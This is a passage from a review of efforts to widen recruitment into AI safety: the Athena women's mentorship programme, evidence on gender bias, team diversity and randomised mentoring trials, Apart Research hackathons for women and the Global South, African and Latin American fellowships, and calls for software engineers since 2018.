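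The researcher who had lost potential mentors by turning them down agreed that the studies were poor but still backed the programme. She thought a researcher's background made no difference in what she called fundamental work, such as interpretability or decision theory, but expected it to help a good deal in applied work. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, for instance, and a researcher's background could help in deciding what to do when the raters disagree. It could also help in designing tests of how a model will affect different groups of people.

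This seems the most sensible position in the thread, and it fits the studies of how toxicity filters can harm speakers of African American English. It also limits the diversity argument considerably, because Athena recruited for technical research in general, including the kinds where she thought background was irrelevant.

Another commenter suggested that any intellectual benefit would come from women's different training, since more of them study biology or psychology. A sceptic agreed, but said Athena should then favour applicants from those subjects. Short welcomed interdisciplinary applicants but did not say she would favour them.

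The exchange became bad-tempered. One woman wrote that so much scrutiny would put her off starting a project in the field, and other readers downvoted her comment. A critic replied that weak evidence deserves criticism whatever the subject, and that few people dare to criticise it on this subject. The critic had a point about the evidence. But the women reading the thread were the people Athena hoped to recruit, and the woman's reaction is at least slight evidence about the culture Short was describing.

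### Whether employers discriminate against women

Some readers supported Athena because they believed male-dominated workplaces exclude women. An anonymous commenter disputed this with figures from Ceci and colleagues' large review of gender bias in academic science. In the 1990s, women were 23% of applicants for tenure-track jobs at the University of Western Ontario and 36% of hires. In French national exams for PhD holders, women in mathematics, physics and philosophy ranked higher when examiners knew their gender than when they didn't.

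The results at two other Canadian universities were less impressive. Women made up 38.9% of applicants and 41.0% of the 105 people hired, about two more women than expected from their share of applicants.

The figures for computer science come from an audit of American and Canadian hiring published in 2003. Women with new doctorates received 0.55 job offers per application, and men 0.19. But the women had applied for six jobs each and the men for 25, which works out at about 3.3 offers per woman and 4.8 per man. People who apply only where they have a good chance will get more offers per application even if employers treat everyone the same, so the audit can't show that departments favoured women.

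Another commenter objected that, of the six kinds of bias the review examined, only hiring favoured women. The review found no difference in three and an advantage for men in two. *A re-evaluation of gender bias in receptiveness to scientific evidence* gives a similar overall picture: biases persist in many parts of science, most have weakened in recent decades, and American universities in some disciplines now seem to prefer women when appointing faculty.

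All this evidence concerns professors, and the anonymous commenter acknowledged having seen nothing on hiring by companies. The best figures from AI safety come from MATS, where women and men have passed selection at about the same rate. Neither set of figures supports the idea that selectors commonly reject women because they are women.

Athena's main claim, however, was about whether women can find mentors and want to stay in the field. A woman who gives up because the senior men she approached for mentorship wanted to date her won't appear in hiring statistics. The critics' evidence therefore doesn't address this claim, although Short had little evidence for it either.

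### Whether mixed teams do better research

Some studies of diversity in research are much larger than the ones Short cited. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Gender-diverse teams produce more novel and higher-impact scientific ideas*, analysed 6.6 million medical papers published between 2000 and 2019. They inferred the authors' gender from their names, and counted a paper as novel if it cited unusual combinations of journals and as high-impact if it was in the top 5% for citations that year.

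Among large teams, 48% of papers by mixed-gender teams were novel and 10.2% were highly cited, compared with 44% and 8.9% of papers by single-gender teams. The gap was wider for teams with a more even gender balance.

Yang and colleagues tried hard to rule out other explanations. They compared papers by the same researchers, in case better scientists happen to work in mixed teams. Mixed teams also had more varied expertise, larger networks and more international members, and accounting for these differences made the advantage smaller but didn't remove it. They still call their study noncausal. A well-funded project may attract both a broader team and more citations, and comparing published papers can't fully account for that.

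Medicine is also the field where one would most expect women to make a difference. *A roadmap for sex- and gender-disaggregated health research* reports that medical papers with women as first or last author more often analyse results by sex or gender. Larks thought this mechanism irrelevant to alignment. Yang and colleagues say their results extend to other sciences, but the link with citations was positive in only 30 of the 45 branches of medicine they examined.

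A study of natural language processing (NLP) comes much closer to alignment, and its results are less encouraging. Zhang, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?*, examined 14,004 papers with at least two authors from the three leading NLP conferences. They measured each team's balance with the Blau index, which is one minus the sum of the squared shares of men and women:

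B = 1 − (p₁² + p₂²)

A team of one gender scores 0 and an evenly split team scores 0.5. One woman and three men score 1 − (0.25² + 0.75²) = 0.375. Zhang and colleagues then fitted a curve for citations in the first two years, adjusting for the topic, the year, the ranking of the authors' institutions and a few other things. The part of the equation that concerns gender is

ln(citations + 1) = 0.844B − 2.288B² + other terms

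The curve rises, peaks at B = 0.184 and then falls. At the peak, about 10% of the team belongs to the less common gender. Putting other teams into the equation gives these predictions:

| Share of the less common gender | Blau index | Citations (plus one) compared with a single-gender team |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 0.18 | 8% more |
| One in five | 0.32 | 4% more |
| One in four | 0.375 | About the same |
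| One in three | 0.44 | 7% fewer |
| Half | 0.5 | 14% fewer |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a small minority brings new ideas, while a larger one splits the team into camps. They offer 5% to 15% as a guide for building teams.

The study is weak support for that advice. Most papers in the sample had two, three or four authors, and a team needs about ten authors to reach the peak at 10% female. Large teams also tend to get more citations, yet the analysis adjusts for size only by separating teams of six or more from smaller ones. The peak may therefore reflect the popularity of papers with very long author lists. A man and a woman who write a paper together always score 0.5, so many of the "balanced" teams are pairs. The study didn't find in NLP what Yang and colleagues found in medicine, but it can't show that balanced teams do worse.

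Other results are mixed. Campbell, Mehtani and colleagues (2013), in *Gender-Heterogeneous Working Groups Produce Higher Quality Science*, found that papers by mixed teams of ecologists received 34% more citations. AlShebli, Rahwan and Woon (2018), in *The preeminence of ethnic diversity in scientific collaboration*, compared five kinds of diversity across more than nine million papers and found that ethnic diversity had a stronger link with citations than gender or the other three. In *The Effect of Gender Diversity on Scientific Team Impact* (2025), which covers over 130,000 mostly biomedical papers, the most cited teams had only women as leaders and only men in supporting roles. In small teams, having both men and women as leaders was associated with fewer citations. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, a review of research on groups, calls the evidence on gender and team performance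 equivocal and mentions one study in which the relationship disappeared once researchers accounted for each member's ability.

Mixed teams probably have a small advantage in some fields, though the cause is uncertain. There is no direct evidence on whether this holds in alignment research, and citations would be a poor measure of whether that research makes AI safer. A funder who supported Athena only because it expected better ideas from mixed teams would be relying on very little evidence.

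### What mentoring does for women's careers

The evidence on mentoring is far better, because two organisations with more applicants than places chose participants at random. One is the American Economic Association, which runs a two-day workshop called CeMENT for women in junior faculty jobs. Groups of four or five participants discuss one another's research with one or two senior women, and panels cover topics such as publishing and tenure.

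*Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) tracked 365 women who applied for mentoring between 2004 and 2014. The organisers randomly offered places to 202 and turned away the other 163, 28 of whom got in later. The analysis allows for these late entrants. The table gives the estimated effect of attending as of 2018, with a 95% margin of error.

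| Position in 2018 | Share of all 365 women | Effect of the workshop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tenured or on the tenure track | 74% | +11.0 ± 11.0 |
| Tenured anywhere | 55% | −5.3 ± 11.6 |
| Tenured in a top-30 department | 9% | +6.9 ± 6.9 |
| Tenured in a top-50 department | 13% | +9.3 ± 8.0 |
| Tenured in an unranked department | 19% | −12.0 ± 9.6 |
| Working outside academia | 23% | −9.5 ± 10.4 |

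The workshop seems to have kept some women in academia and helped others reach better departments. It had no detectable effect on whether they got tenure anywhere, because gains at top departments and losses at unranked ones roughly cancelled out. Several of the margins come close to zero, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single row. The result is still remarkable for two days of meetings, though many participants stayed in touch for years.

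An earlier report on the same trial shows why early results should be read with caution. In *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?*, Blau, Currie and colleagues (2010) found that after five years the women in the 2004 workshop had three more publications each than those turned away. Across all six workshops, the gain before tenure was smaller, at 1.6 publications.

The other trial is closer to what Athena does. Dare IT, a Polish organisation, pairs women who want a technology job with senior women in the industry for four months of weekly meetings. Athey and Palikot (2022), in *Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women*, asked each mentor to choose two applicants, then randomly assigned one of each pair to the programme. A year after the programme ended, 61% of the 151 women with mentors had technology jobs, compared with 46% of the 147 without.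 The 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points.

Mentoring also added about 53 contacts to the women's LinkedIn networks. It appeared to help most where women had few professional contacts, raising employment by 26 percentage points for women in small towns and by only 3 for those in Warsaw, though the difference could be due to chance. If the pattern holds, a remote programme like Athena should look for fellows far from London and the Bay Area.

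Athey and Palikot also tested a cheaper programme without mentors, in which women completed six practical assignments and produced a piece of work to show employers. It cost about $15 a person and raised technology employment from 27% to 38%. Women with less than five years of work experience gained the most, while mentoring did more for those with longer careers. Athena is mainly for people at an early stage in AI safety, but some of them are experienced engineers, who may benefit more from introductions than from another project.

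The benefit of mentorship also depends on who is selected. Dare IT's more experienced mentors tended to pick applicants with weaker job prospects, and their mentees gained more. Less experienced mentors favoured women who would probably have found jobs anyway. Athena's interviewers could easily make the same mistake, because they would naturally favour the most impressive candidates.

These results may not fully carry over to AI safety. The Polish women were entering an industry with 250,000 workers and strong demand for more, while AI safety employs a few thousand people and has a shortage of jobs. If mentoring helps a woman win a place at MATS, somebody else doesn't get it, and the field gains only the difference between what the two would contribute. This hardly matters if the aim is to have more women in the field, but it greatly weakens the argument that the field needs everyone it can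 get. That argument works best for women who bring scarce skills or who would otherwise leave.

The trial with economists is a better guide to retaining women who have already entered the field. However, those economists had doctorates and mostly academic jobs, and could aim for tenure, while many safety researchers rely on one grant after another. The mentors in both trials were senior women. Athena promised "established researchers" without specifying their gender, and it would have struggled to find twelve who were women, because men outnumbered women in the field by about nine to one.

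Both trials compared a women's programme with no programme, so neither supports Short's argument for women-only settings in particular. To find out whether women do better in a women's programme than in a mixed one, researchers would have to assign some women to each, and nobody seems to have tried this in AI safety.

### What Athena's fellows said

When Short asked for money for the second round, Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor, asked how much difference the first had made. He pointed out that the fellows who had gone on to MATS and other programmes might have got in anyway.

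Short replied that she had surveyed the fellows before, during and after the programme and that their feedback was positive. She hadn't asked directly about counterfactual impact and wasn't sure that asking was the best way to measure it. The closest question she had asked was whether Athena "will offer distinctive advantages or methods" for entering alignment that fellows couldn't find elsewhere. Ten said yes, one said "to some extent", and one said the programme was good but so were other AI fellowships.

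Twelve of the 13 fellows answered, which is an excellent response rate, but their answers can't settle Nanda's question. The survey question was about what the programme *will* offer, so it measured expectations, and someone could find Athena unique and still have entered the field without it. The comments Athena has published are warm but also inconclusive. One fellow felt much more confident about applying for jobs. Another was pleased to see so many women and to meet people from outside effective altruism. A mentor, Adrià Alonso, thought the programme brought in competent researchers who might not have entered the field otherwise.

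The Polish trial shows how misleading a list of successful graduates can be. If Athena had the same results, eight of its 13 fellows would have found jobs in the field, but six of those eight would have done so without the programme. Adding two people would still be good value for what Athena costs.

No realistic trial could confirm a rise from 46% to 61%. Detecting one with the conventional 80% probability would take about 170 people in each group, and Athena would need 13 rounds of 13 fellows to reach that number. Short could still get better evidence than a satisfaction survey provides by asking applicants which other programmes had accepted them, then finding out a year later what the fellows and the best of the rejected applicants were doing. With only 13 fellows in a round, Short could also interview each of them about what they would have done without the programme.

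Before the first round, Short wrote in the forum thread that the results would speak for themselves. A commenter then asked her to state in advance what would count as success or failure, but she doesn't seem to have replied. BASE, by contrast, set its targets in advance. In her exchange with Nanda, Short offered a retrospective to interested funders, but Athena doesn't seem to have published one.

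### The Epoch and Forecasting Research Institute mentorship

A similar programme preceded Athena. In June 2023, Epoch AI (2023), a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, announced a summer mentorship with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions. It was for women, non-binary people and transgender people of all genders, aged over 21, who wanted to work on AI forecasting. Projects might involve measuring how much text language models can process at once, or estimating how much computing power the largest AI companies have.

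Athena looked for people with research or technical experience, whereas Epoch AI's programme accepted people at any level and encouraged them to apply even if they doubted that they were suitable. That encouragement may matter in a field where capable people rule themselves out. Each Epoch AI participant worked with a partner and had one of the six mentors, and everyone met once a week.

Athena was also easier to fit around other commitments, because it lasted nine weeks, took about ten hours a week and was entirely online. Participants could ask for a $1,000 stipend, or roughly $11 an hour. Epoch AI accepted applicants from anywhere in the world but scheduled meetings between 4 and 7 p.m. UK time, which is convenient in Lagos or São Paulo but after midnight in Tokyo.

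Epoch AI doesn't appear to have published how many people took part or what they did next. The two programmes recruited similar people within a few months of each other, so counting how many from each were still working on AI two years later would have given funders a first idea of whether the retreat in Oxford was worth paying for.

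## Apart Research's hackathons for women and for the Global South

Apart Research, a nonprofit that works mostly online, runs research hackathons that take newcomers a weekend, compared with the two months of part-time research that Athena asks of women. It has run more than 50, including one for women in March 2025 and one in June 2026 for the Global South, the lower- and middle-income countries of Latin America, Africa and Asia. In Colombia and Mexico, where the organisers have published their accounts, a place cost roughly $100 or less, and most participants were new to AI safety research. Few of them are known to have reached a fellowship so far. Apart doesn't seem to have published how many participants in the women's hackathon were women.

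### From a weekend to a fellowship

At an Apart hackathon, small teams choose a problem in one of the event's tracks, such as AI security or governance. They have about 48 hours to study it and write a short report (four to eight pages at the Global South event). Judges score the reports, and the best teams win small cash prizes.

Apart then invites promising teams to its Studio, where they spend four to six weeks turning the report into a research proposal. Teams fill in short weekly progress forms and can request feedback sessions, according to Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio*. Those with the best proposals can join a remote, part-time fellowship of four to six months and try to publish a paper. Apart expects most people to leave after the weekend because it prefers to concentrate its money on a few.

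By November 2025, Apart Research counted more than 5,000 participants at 45 hackathons, 485 reports, 105 fellows, 22 peer-reviewed papers and 30 people placed in jobs. It now reports over 6,000 participants and 55 events, but still 22 papers. The paper count is probably out of date, since Apart was already using it in the first half of 2025 and has had at least one more paper accepted.

Apart probably counts everyone who signed up as a participant. It has received about one report for every ten participants, compared with one for every three attendees in Colombia and Mexico. *Can startups be impactful in AI safety* describes an earlier Apart hackathon with 101 sign-ups and 11 final entries, almost the same as Apart's overall ratio. If a typical report has three authors, fewer than 1,500 of the 5,000 participants finished a report, and the 105 fellows would be about 7% of those who did.

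The 30 jobs include one at METR, which hired an entrepreneur with a physics background largely because of his project at a 2024 hackathon. Apart Research may not know about some other cases. In an early funding request, *Six-month support for a Program Manager*, it admitted that it lacked the staff to follow everyone's career, and by late 2025 it still had little data on people who took part at local sites. But the count also includes people who would have found a job in the field anyway.

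Hackathons are the least expensive stage of Apart Research's program. In 2025 Apart told donors that $200 would pay for three hackathon participants, or $67 each, and later that $12,500 would pay for an event with over 300, or about $42 each. A Studio place costs about $1,000 and a fellowship place about $5,000. Apart estimates that a published paper costs $25,000, which is consistent with its record of nearly five fellows per paper.

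### The women's hackathon

The Women in AI Safety Hackathon ran from 7 to 10 March 2025, over International Women's Day. Apart organised it with BlueDot Impact and Women Who Do Data. According to the Paris site's announcement, 42AI's *Hackathon Women in AI Safety Research*, the event was open to men as well as women and required no AI safety experience. More than 350 people took part worldwide.

Teams could choose from three tracks: interpretability, social science (such as using psychology to study how models behave), and public education. For the public education track, AISIG, a Dutch AI safety group, suggested games for people without a technical background. Women in Tech Dubai's *Women in AI Safety Hackathon* advertised a $600 prize for each track and $400 in computing credits for participants.

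The range of tracks could have helped test the difference in research interests that MATS found between men and women. MATS applicants were competing for a place, while hackathon newcomers risk only a weekend, so the number of women who chose interpretability would have been a better guide than MATS applications to what women want to try.

The Paris site belonged to 42AI, an artificial intelligence club at the programming school 42. The club's event page, *Women in AI Safety Hackathon*, lists 45 attendees. Five teams, with 15 members in total, submitted reports on subjects such as bias in CV-screening software and guardrails for medical chatbots. The club's account of the weekend, *Hackathon Women in AI Safety*, adds that most of them had never tried to write a research paper.

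Apart doesn't appear to have published women's share of the participants, reports, prizes or invitations to the Studio, so readers can't tell whether the event attracted more women than Apart's other hackathons, or whether women were as likely as men to continue. Apart could answer both questions within a year or so by adding an optional question about gender to the sign-up form for every hackathon.

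The most comparable trial is of the cheaper of the two Polish programmes, in which producing a sample of work helped women get technology jobs. A hackathon report is also a sample of work, but employers would probably find a first draft written in one weekend less persuasive.

### The Global South hackathon and its regional prizes

The Global South hackathon took place from 19 to 21 June 2026 at 17 local hubs, with some teams working remotely. Teams submitted 216 reports. Most of the detailed figures come from *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (Gelves, 2026). Gelves organised the Colombian hub and had access to Apart's internal list of projects.

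Apart named six winners and seven honourable mentions. It divided the winning places by region, and the regions did not get them in proportion to their reports:

| Region | Winning places | Reports from hub cities | Reports per winning place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 3 | 45 | 15 |
| Asia-Pacific | 2 | 52 | 26 |
| Africa | 1 | 32 | 32 |

On these figures, an average team in Latin America was about twice as likely to win as an average team in Africa. The true odds may differ, because another 87 reports came from outside the hub cities and Gelves doesn't give their regions. One team in Da Nang, Vietnam, ranked in the top 5% of all reports but received neither a prize nor an honourable mention.

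A win therefore means that a report was among the best from its region. Regional prizes are a reasonable way to encourage new communities, and Electric Sheep and Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* listing for Bengaluru offered the winning team $1,000, a useful sum for a student. But fellowship reviewers who see "winner" on an application should also ask for the overall ranking. Colombian teams, two of them from the Bogotá hub, took all three Latin American places. They seem to have been strong overall too, since three of the hub's 11 reports were in the overall top 5%, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

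Four of the six winners worked outside any hub. Hub cities produced 60% of the reports, about 70% of those in the top fifth and just under half of those in the top tenth. The 16 hub cities other than Bogotá had 24 of their 118 reports in the top fifth, the share expected by chance. Working in a hub evidently doesn't guarantee a better report, so the case for paying for hubs depends on whether they reach people who wouldn't have joined online or keep more people involved afterwards.

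### Who came in Colombia and Mexico, and who continued

In Bogotá, Gelves received 179 applications for about 40 places, accepted around 60 people to allow for dropouts, and preferred those who had already engaged with AI safety. Each applicant had to describe a problem they wanted to work on and a first approach. In Mexico, hubs in Mérida and Guadalajara had 106 registrations and 65 participants, mostly students or people early in their careers (Montalvo, Valdivia and colleagues, 2026, *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico*).

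| | Paris, women's hackathon | Bogotá | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied or registered | – | 179 | 106 |
| Attended | 45 | 33 | 65 |
| Reports | 5 | 11 | 19 |
| Attendees who submitted | 15 (33%) | 25 (76%) | Nearly all |
| Known to have continued | – | 9 of the 16 surveyed | One team, in Apart's fellowship |
| Local cost per attendee | – | $104 | About $35 |

(Gelves's list credits the two Mexican cities with only 14 reports. Teams gave their own locations, and some may have named another town.)

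Nobody in the Mexican group had published or done research on AI safety, and only a few had any informal exposure to it. Many arrived expecting to build a product, so mentors spent part of the first day steering them towards research questions. Of the 13 people who answered a survey before the Bogotá hackathon, two had published work on AI safety and nine had at most taken a course or read about it.

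The rankings cast doubt on Montalvo and colleagues' conclusion that experience mattered less than they had expected. Of the 19 Mexican reports, one ranked in the overall top fifth and four in the top half. If the reports had been average, about four would have ranked in the top fifth and nine or ten in the top half. Bad luck is unlikely to explain so few in the top half. Bogotá, which chose people with some background and a concrete idea, had six of its 11 reports in the top fifth. Mentoring and other differences may have contributed, but selection is the obvious explanation. Bogotá's higher rankings don't make it the better event, because Mexico introduced twice as many people to the field at a lower cost.

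Bogotá spent about $3,430, nearly half of it on food, and rented a house where participants from other cities could sleep. Mexico had free venues from a university and a state government. Neither event's cost includes the organisers' unpaid work, or the judging, platform and prizes, which Apart paid for. If Gelves put in 15 hours a week for the six weeks of preparation, paying for that time at $20 an hour would raise Bogotá's cost per attendee from $104 to almost $160.

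Gelves spent about $180 on LinkedIn adverts, which brought in one application. Almost all the others came through direct messages to professors and to local technology groups on WhatsApp.

The figures on continued research are encouraging but tentative. In the survey after the Bogotá event, 14 of 16 people said they were trying to move into AI safety, a figure Gelves advises treating with caution, and nine said they were continuing their project or starting related work. Even if none of the 17 people who didn't answer carried on, that is 27% of those who attended, at about $380 each. But people often report such plans in the weeks after an exciting weekend, and asking again a year later would give much better evidence. When Gelves wrote in July, Apart hadn't yet decided which Bogotá teams to take further. From the Mexico event, it chose one team for its fellowship, with a project on regulating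 AI in a middle power.

### What distance adds to a newcomer's difficulties

People in Lagos or Lima compete for the same fellowships as people in London, but have to pay more to do so. *On-ramps for mid-career non-Anglophone entrants to AI safety*, an essay by an editor who spent fifteen years in Russian-language media before moving to the United States, gives the fullest account of the costs. Attending a conference abroad means buying a ticket and a flight at prices set for richer countries, and perhaps getting a visa and taking time off paid work. People who watch online can see the talks but miss the conversations where attendees hear about jobs and projects.

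The essay draws on one person's experience, but it usefully separates two problems newcomers face: an unfamiliar degree and the lack of a professional network. Newcomers can partly make up for the degree by producing work that employers can inspect, but they can't build a network alone. An online hackathon helps with the first problem, and a local hub helps a little with the second, although newcomers mostly meet other newcomers there.

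Experienced mentors are scarce outside the main centres. Bogotá had good governance mentors on site, but its strongest technical mentors joined online from Europe, and technical teams told Gelves they needed more in-person help. In *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, an organiser in Ibadan, Nigeria, estimates that the people doing AI safety work in Africa "can be counted on two hands". That estimate is surely too low, since teams in five African cities submitted 32 reports to the hackathon. A reader replied with a list of African groups, including one the organiser had never heard of, so part of the problem may be that people in the region can't find one another.

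Remote teams also have to cope with time zones. *Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society* quotes Akash Kundu, later an Apart fellow, who took part in a hackathon from India with teammates in New York and Taiwan, which are at least twelve hours apart. A team like this can hand work from one member to the next, but there are few hours in a weekend when everyone is awake.

Equipment and language can also be barriers. The Bogotá house had unreliable internet and the hub had no computing credits, so participants used their own mobile data and paid for their own processors. Montalvo and colleagues ran the Mexican event mainly in Spanish and believe this removed a barrier. The editor's essay describes a less visible barrier, that researchers may mistake an unfamiliar style of argument for poor reasoning. The Mexican project that entered the fellowship has a Spanish title, so using Spanish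 did not rule out selection.

### Programmes that last longer than a weekend

ILINA, a programme in Kenya for students and recent graduates from across Africa, runs for much longer than a hackathon. In its 2024 call for applications, ILINA offered a 12-week seminar, in Nairobi or online, and then a three-month project with a mentor for its fellows. Fellows had to work at least 20 hours a week on the project and received $3,500.

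The seminar assumes almost no prior knowledge. Abungu's 2025 syllabus, *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus*, starts with what a computer is and how it works. Later classes cover catastrophic risk, company safety policies, audits and legal liability. In the last three weeks, students learn how to choose a research question, review evidence and write up their work. ILINA has three months to teach its fellows before they start a project, whereas the Mexican hubs had to explain what research is on the first day.

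ILINA also gives its fellows more reason to study problems that affect their own region. Its *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* includes African AI policy, the effect of European law on the Global South, and harms that advanced AI could cause specifically in poorer countries. Other topics, such as whistleblower protection, are not specific to any region.

The fellowship's low pay is a weakness. The 2026 *Junior Research Fellowship* listing gives a stipend of $5,000 for a mostly remote programme, with seminars from April to June and project work from August to November. For the project work alone, at 20 hours a week for four months, the stipend comes to about $14 an hour, less than half of what MATS pays. The ILINA Program wants to raise it to $12,000, close to the MATS rate, but its funding appeal, *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, was still $79,950 short of its goal.

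ILINA costs about the same per person as Apart's own fellowship, which is a fairer comparison than the Bogotá hackathon because the hackathon does a different job. One ILINA stipend would pay for 48 places at the hackathon. Apart spends a little on each of many people, then selects among them based on what they produce in two days. ILINA selects people earlier and teaches them for longer, which should suit people who learn quickly but can't yet write a good report. Neither has shown that its method is better. ILINA's 2024 call lists fellowships that former participants joined, including one at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, but not how many people joined them.

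The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship ran in Cape Town for three months in early 2026, with mentors from institutions such as MIT, Oxford and Google DeepMind. Its organisers wanted a fellowship in the region to help researchers who struggle to get visas elsewhere. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* reports over 1,000 applicants from around the world and a cost of about $20,500 per fellow, nearly half of it for the stipend. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports ten fellows, which means about 1% of applicants were accepted, compared with 5% at MATS. One fellow was named Akash Kundu, apparently the same person who had started with a weekend hackathon in India.

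Latin America's strongest example is a community of a couple of hundred people in Buenos Aires that runs courses, weekly workshops and a six-month scholarship with a stipend and a mentor. Members have published research, much of it begun at Apart hackathons. But in *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a Brazilian researcher points out that two of the region's best-known programmes, Condor Camp and a fellowship in Mexico City, have closed, and that no university there has a technical alignment lab. The researcher argues that without such a lab, work from weekend events never builds into a research programme. Most of the money comes from a few foreign funders, so losing one could close several programmes.

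Gelves wants to build something similar in Colombia and thinks the main obstacle is organisers' time, since 179 people applied and the hub was cheap. Participants want to keep working, but Gelves has a full-time job and runs the community in the evenings and on weekends.

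## The call for software engineers since 2018

Hackathons mostly reach people who have never done research. Since 2018, AI safety organisations have also appealed to software engineers, who already have a skill the field needs and far outnumber its researchers. The case for recruiting them was strong when researchers began experimenting on large models. It still holds for experienced engineers, but AI now does much of the programming that newcomers used to do.

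### What the field asked for

In 2018 the field had few jobs for anyone. An engineer who asked around the Bay Area estimated that OpenAI's safety team had four to seven researchers and two to five research engineers, and listed openings there and at four other organisations. The engineer did not mention a doctorate as a requirement, and thought an experienced programmer could learn the machine learning OpenAI wanted in two to eight months of full-time study. MIRI, a nonprofit known for mathematical work on alignment, cared more about general programming ability. A MIRI employee replied that it would hire dozens of engineers if it could, but would probably hire about ten in the following year.

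Catherine Olsson, then at the research lab Google Brain, gave more detailed advice in 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018). She wrote that neither software nor machine learning jobs on safety teams required a doctorate. Software jobs required a technical degree or comparable experience, the ability to pass a Google interview, an interest in safety and usually a willingness to move to London or the Bay Area. Machine learning jobs also required practice at writing and debugging learning algorithms, which she expected to take at least 200 hours.

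*AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, published in November 2021 by Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, is the best-known appeal. Jones wrote that a shortage of great engineers was limiting the company's safety work, and that several other organisations felt the same. He required only that applicants be great software engineers and easy to get on with. Experience with machine learning papers or very large computer systems was welcome, but several of his colleagues had little or none when they joined.

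Jones suggested that engineers ask themselves whether they could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine learning library such as PyTorch or fix a serious bug in it. If they could, he said, the main safety labs wanted to interview them that day. He also asked engineers he met what they thought about AI and the future, and hoped for a careful answer.

Six days after publishing the post, Jones (2021), in *[Job] AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic*, repeated the appeal on the Women in Machine Learning mailing list, taking it beyond the forums where men are more likely than women to find the field. The message has only 32 views in the list's web archive, though members may have read it by email.

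A year later, Ought's *AI safety needs great product builders* (2022) extended the invitation to web developers, designers and product managers. Ought, a nonprofit that built research tools using language models, argued that people with these skills could contribute without deep knowledge of machine learning. Openings had multiplied by then. The writer of *There are currently more than 100 open EA-aligned tech jobs* had left an effective altruism conference in 2018 with the impression that engineers were useful only for earning money to donate. (The 100 jobs covered the movement's other causes as well as AI.)

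80,000 Hours has a standing invitation to engineers without machine learning experience. It also passes on Google DeepMind's rough test for research engineers, which is whether they can reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. Much of this guidance dates from 2023, before AI agents could do a large part of that work.

### The argument for engineers

Jones's argument starts with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Until then, safety researchers could mostly just predict what might go wrong with advanced AI. GPT-3 was capable enough that some of its faults might resemble those of later, more dangerous systems, so researchers could study those faults and test remedies.

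Experiments on large models need large software systems, which Jones estimated at hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code per project. In the older style of research, a scientist wrote a quick prototype and engineers tidied it up, but now the prototype itself required serious engineering. Few people in AI safety had learned to manage code on that scale. A researcher with poor tools loses days to broken software and may never attempt the experiments that the software can't handle.

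The last step in the argument is that a good engineer can learn the necessary machine learning in months, which is presumably quicker than turning a researcher into a great engineer. Jones estimated a few months of full-time study for someone who already knew calculus, linear algebra and probability. He thought anyone else would need longer, though how long was harder to predict.

Daniel Ziegler's move into AI safety was the model case. In January 2018 Ziegler, a strong software engineer who knew only basic machine learning, asked the head of OpenAI's safety team, Dario Amodei, what to study. Ziegler and a housemate then spent about six full-time weeks on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. They read 20 to 30 papers, wrote several well-known algorithms from scratch and tested them on simple games, spending two to ten days on each algorithm. Ziegler then interviewed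 for the team and got the job.

Six weeks is fast, but Olsson chose a success to illustrate her guide, and Ziegler got his plan from the person who was hiring. An equally good engineer without that contact might have spent the six weeks on the wrong subfield.

The shortage was also narrower than the title of Jones's post suggests, because the field had plenty of willing engineers but few organisations with the time to train them. One reader was surprised to hear of any shortage, since most people at effective altruism meetups in the Bay Area and Boston seemed to be software engineers. Jones replied that many didn't know they were wanted, that others had the wrong kind of experience, and that Anthropic was looking for "very, very good software engineers". Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit, had 500 applicants for the 30 places in its machine learning bootcamp and turned away many who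 seemed promising.

### Engineers' doubts

Many engineers couldn't tell what the jobs involved. One web developer in Japan spent about 15 hours reading about the field and found only two articles and a careers profile that described what engineers did there. Organisations with very different research plans listed nearly identical skills, and some asked for experience with user interfaces without explaining why. A research engineer at Google DeepMind replied that interfaces were mostly for collecting people's ratings of a model's answers, and that the greatest demand was for people who could keep large models running efficiently. The same engineer guessed that if 100 qualified people wanted to join a team, the team could take only a handful a year.

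Commenters on Jones's post gave several reasons for not applying. One experienced engineer was raising a child and could work only part-time and remotely. Another lived in Ukraine and asked about remote work, which Anthropic didn't offer, although it sponsored visas. A self-taught web programmer had spent four frustrating years looking for a way in. To this programmer, people in the field seemed to be announcing an emergency while telling everyone outside the top 1% of programmers or the Bay Area that they couldn't help. Jones acknowledged that Anthropic lost some talent because of the location rule, but thought the benefit to the company's culture was worth it.

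Pay was another worry. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that hiring managers at organisations with fewer than 50 staff couldn't compete with the salaries at big technology companies and wanted people who cared about more than money. An engineer who needs to retrain first may also go months without a salary. One engineer who made the move advises others to allow about a year for study and job hunting, and to make sure they can afford it.

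The most serious doubt is that an engineer who joins an AI company to make AI safer may end up making it more powerful, and there is some evidence for this. In 2018, the software job on OpenAI's safety team included collecting data for larger language models. To show that engineers matter to research, Jones mentioned that the GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers, but that paper also did much to speed up the race to build larger models. According to METR's *Engineering Lead* notice, Ziegler's work at OpenAI included core parts of the infrastructure for GPT-3 and early methods of training models on human feedback. Those methods make models follow instructions better, which helps alignment and also makes the models easier to sell.

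80,000 Hours warns about this risk but recommends the leading AI companies as probably the best places to learn. Engineers can reduce the risk by working for an organisation that tests models instead of building them, such as METR or the British government's AI Security Institute. These jobs may pay less and offer less access to the systems that most need study.

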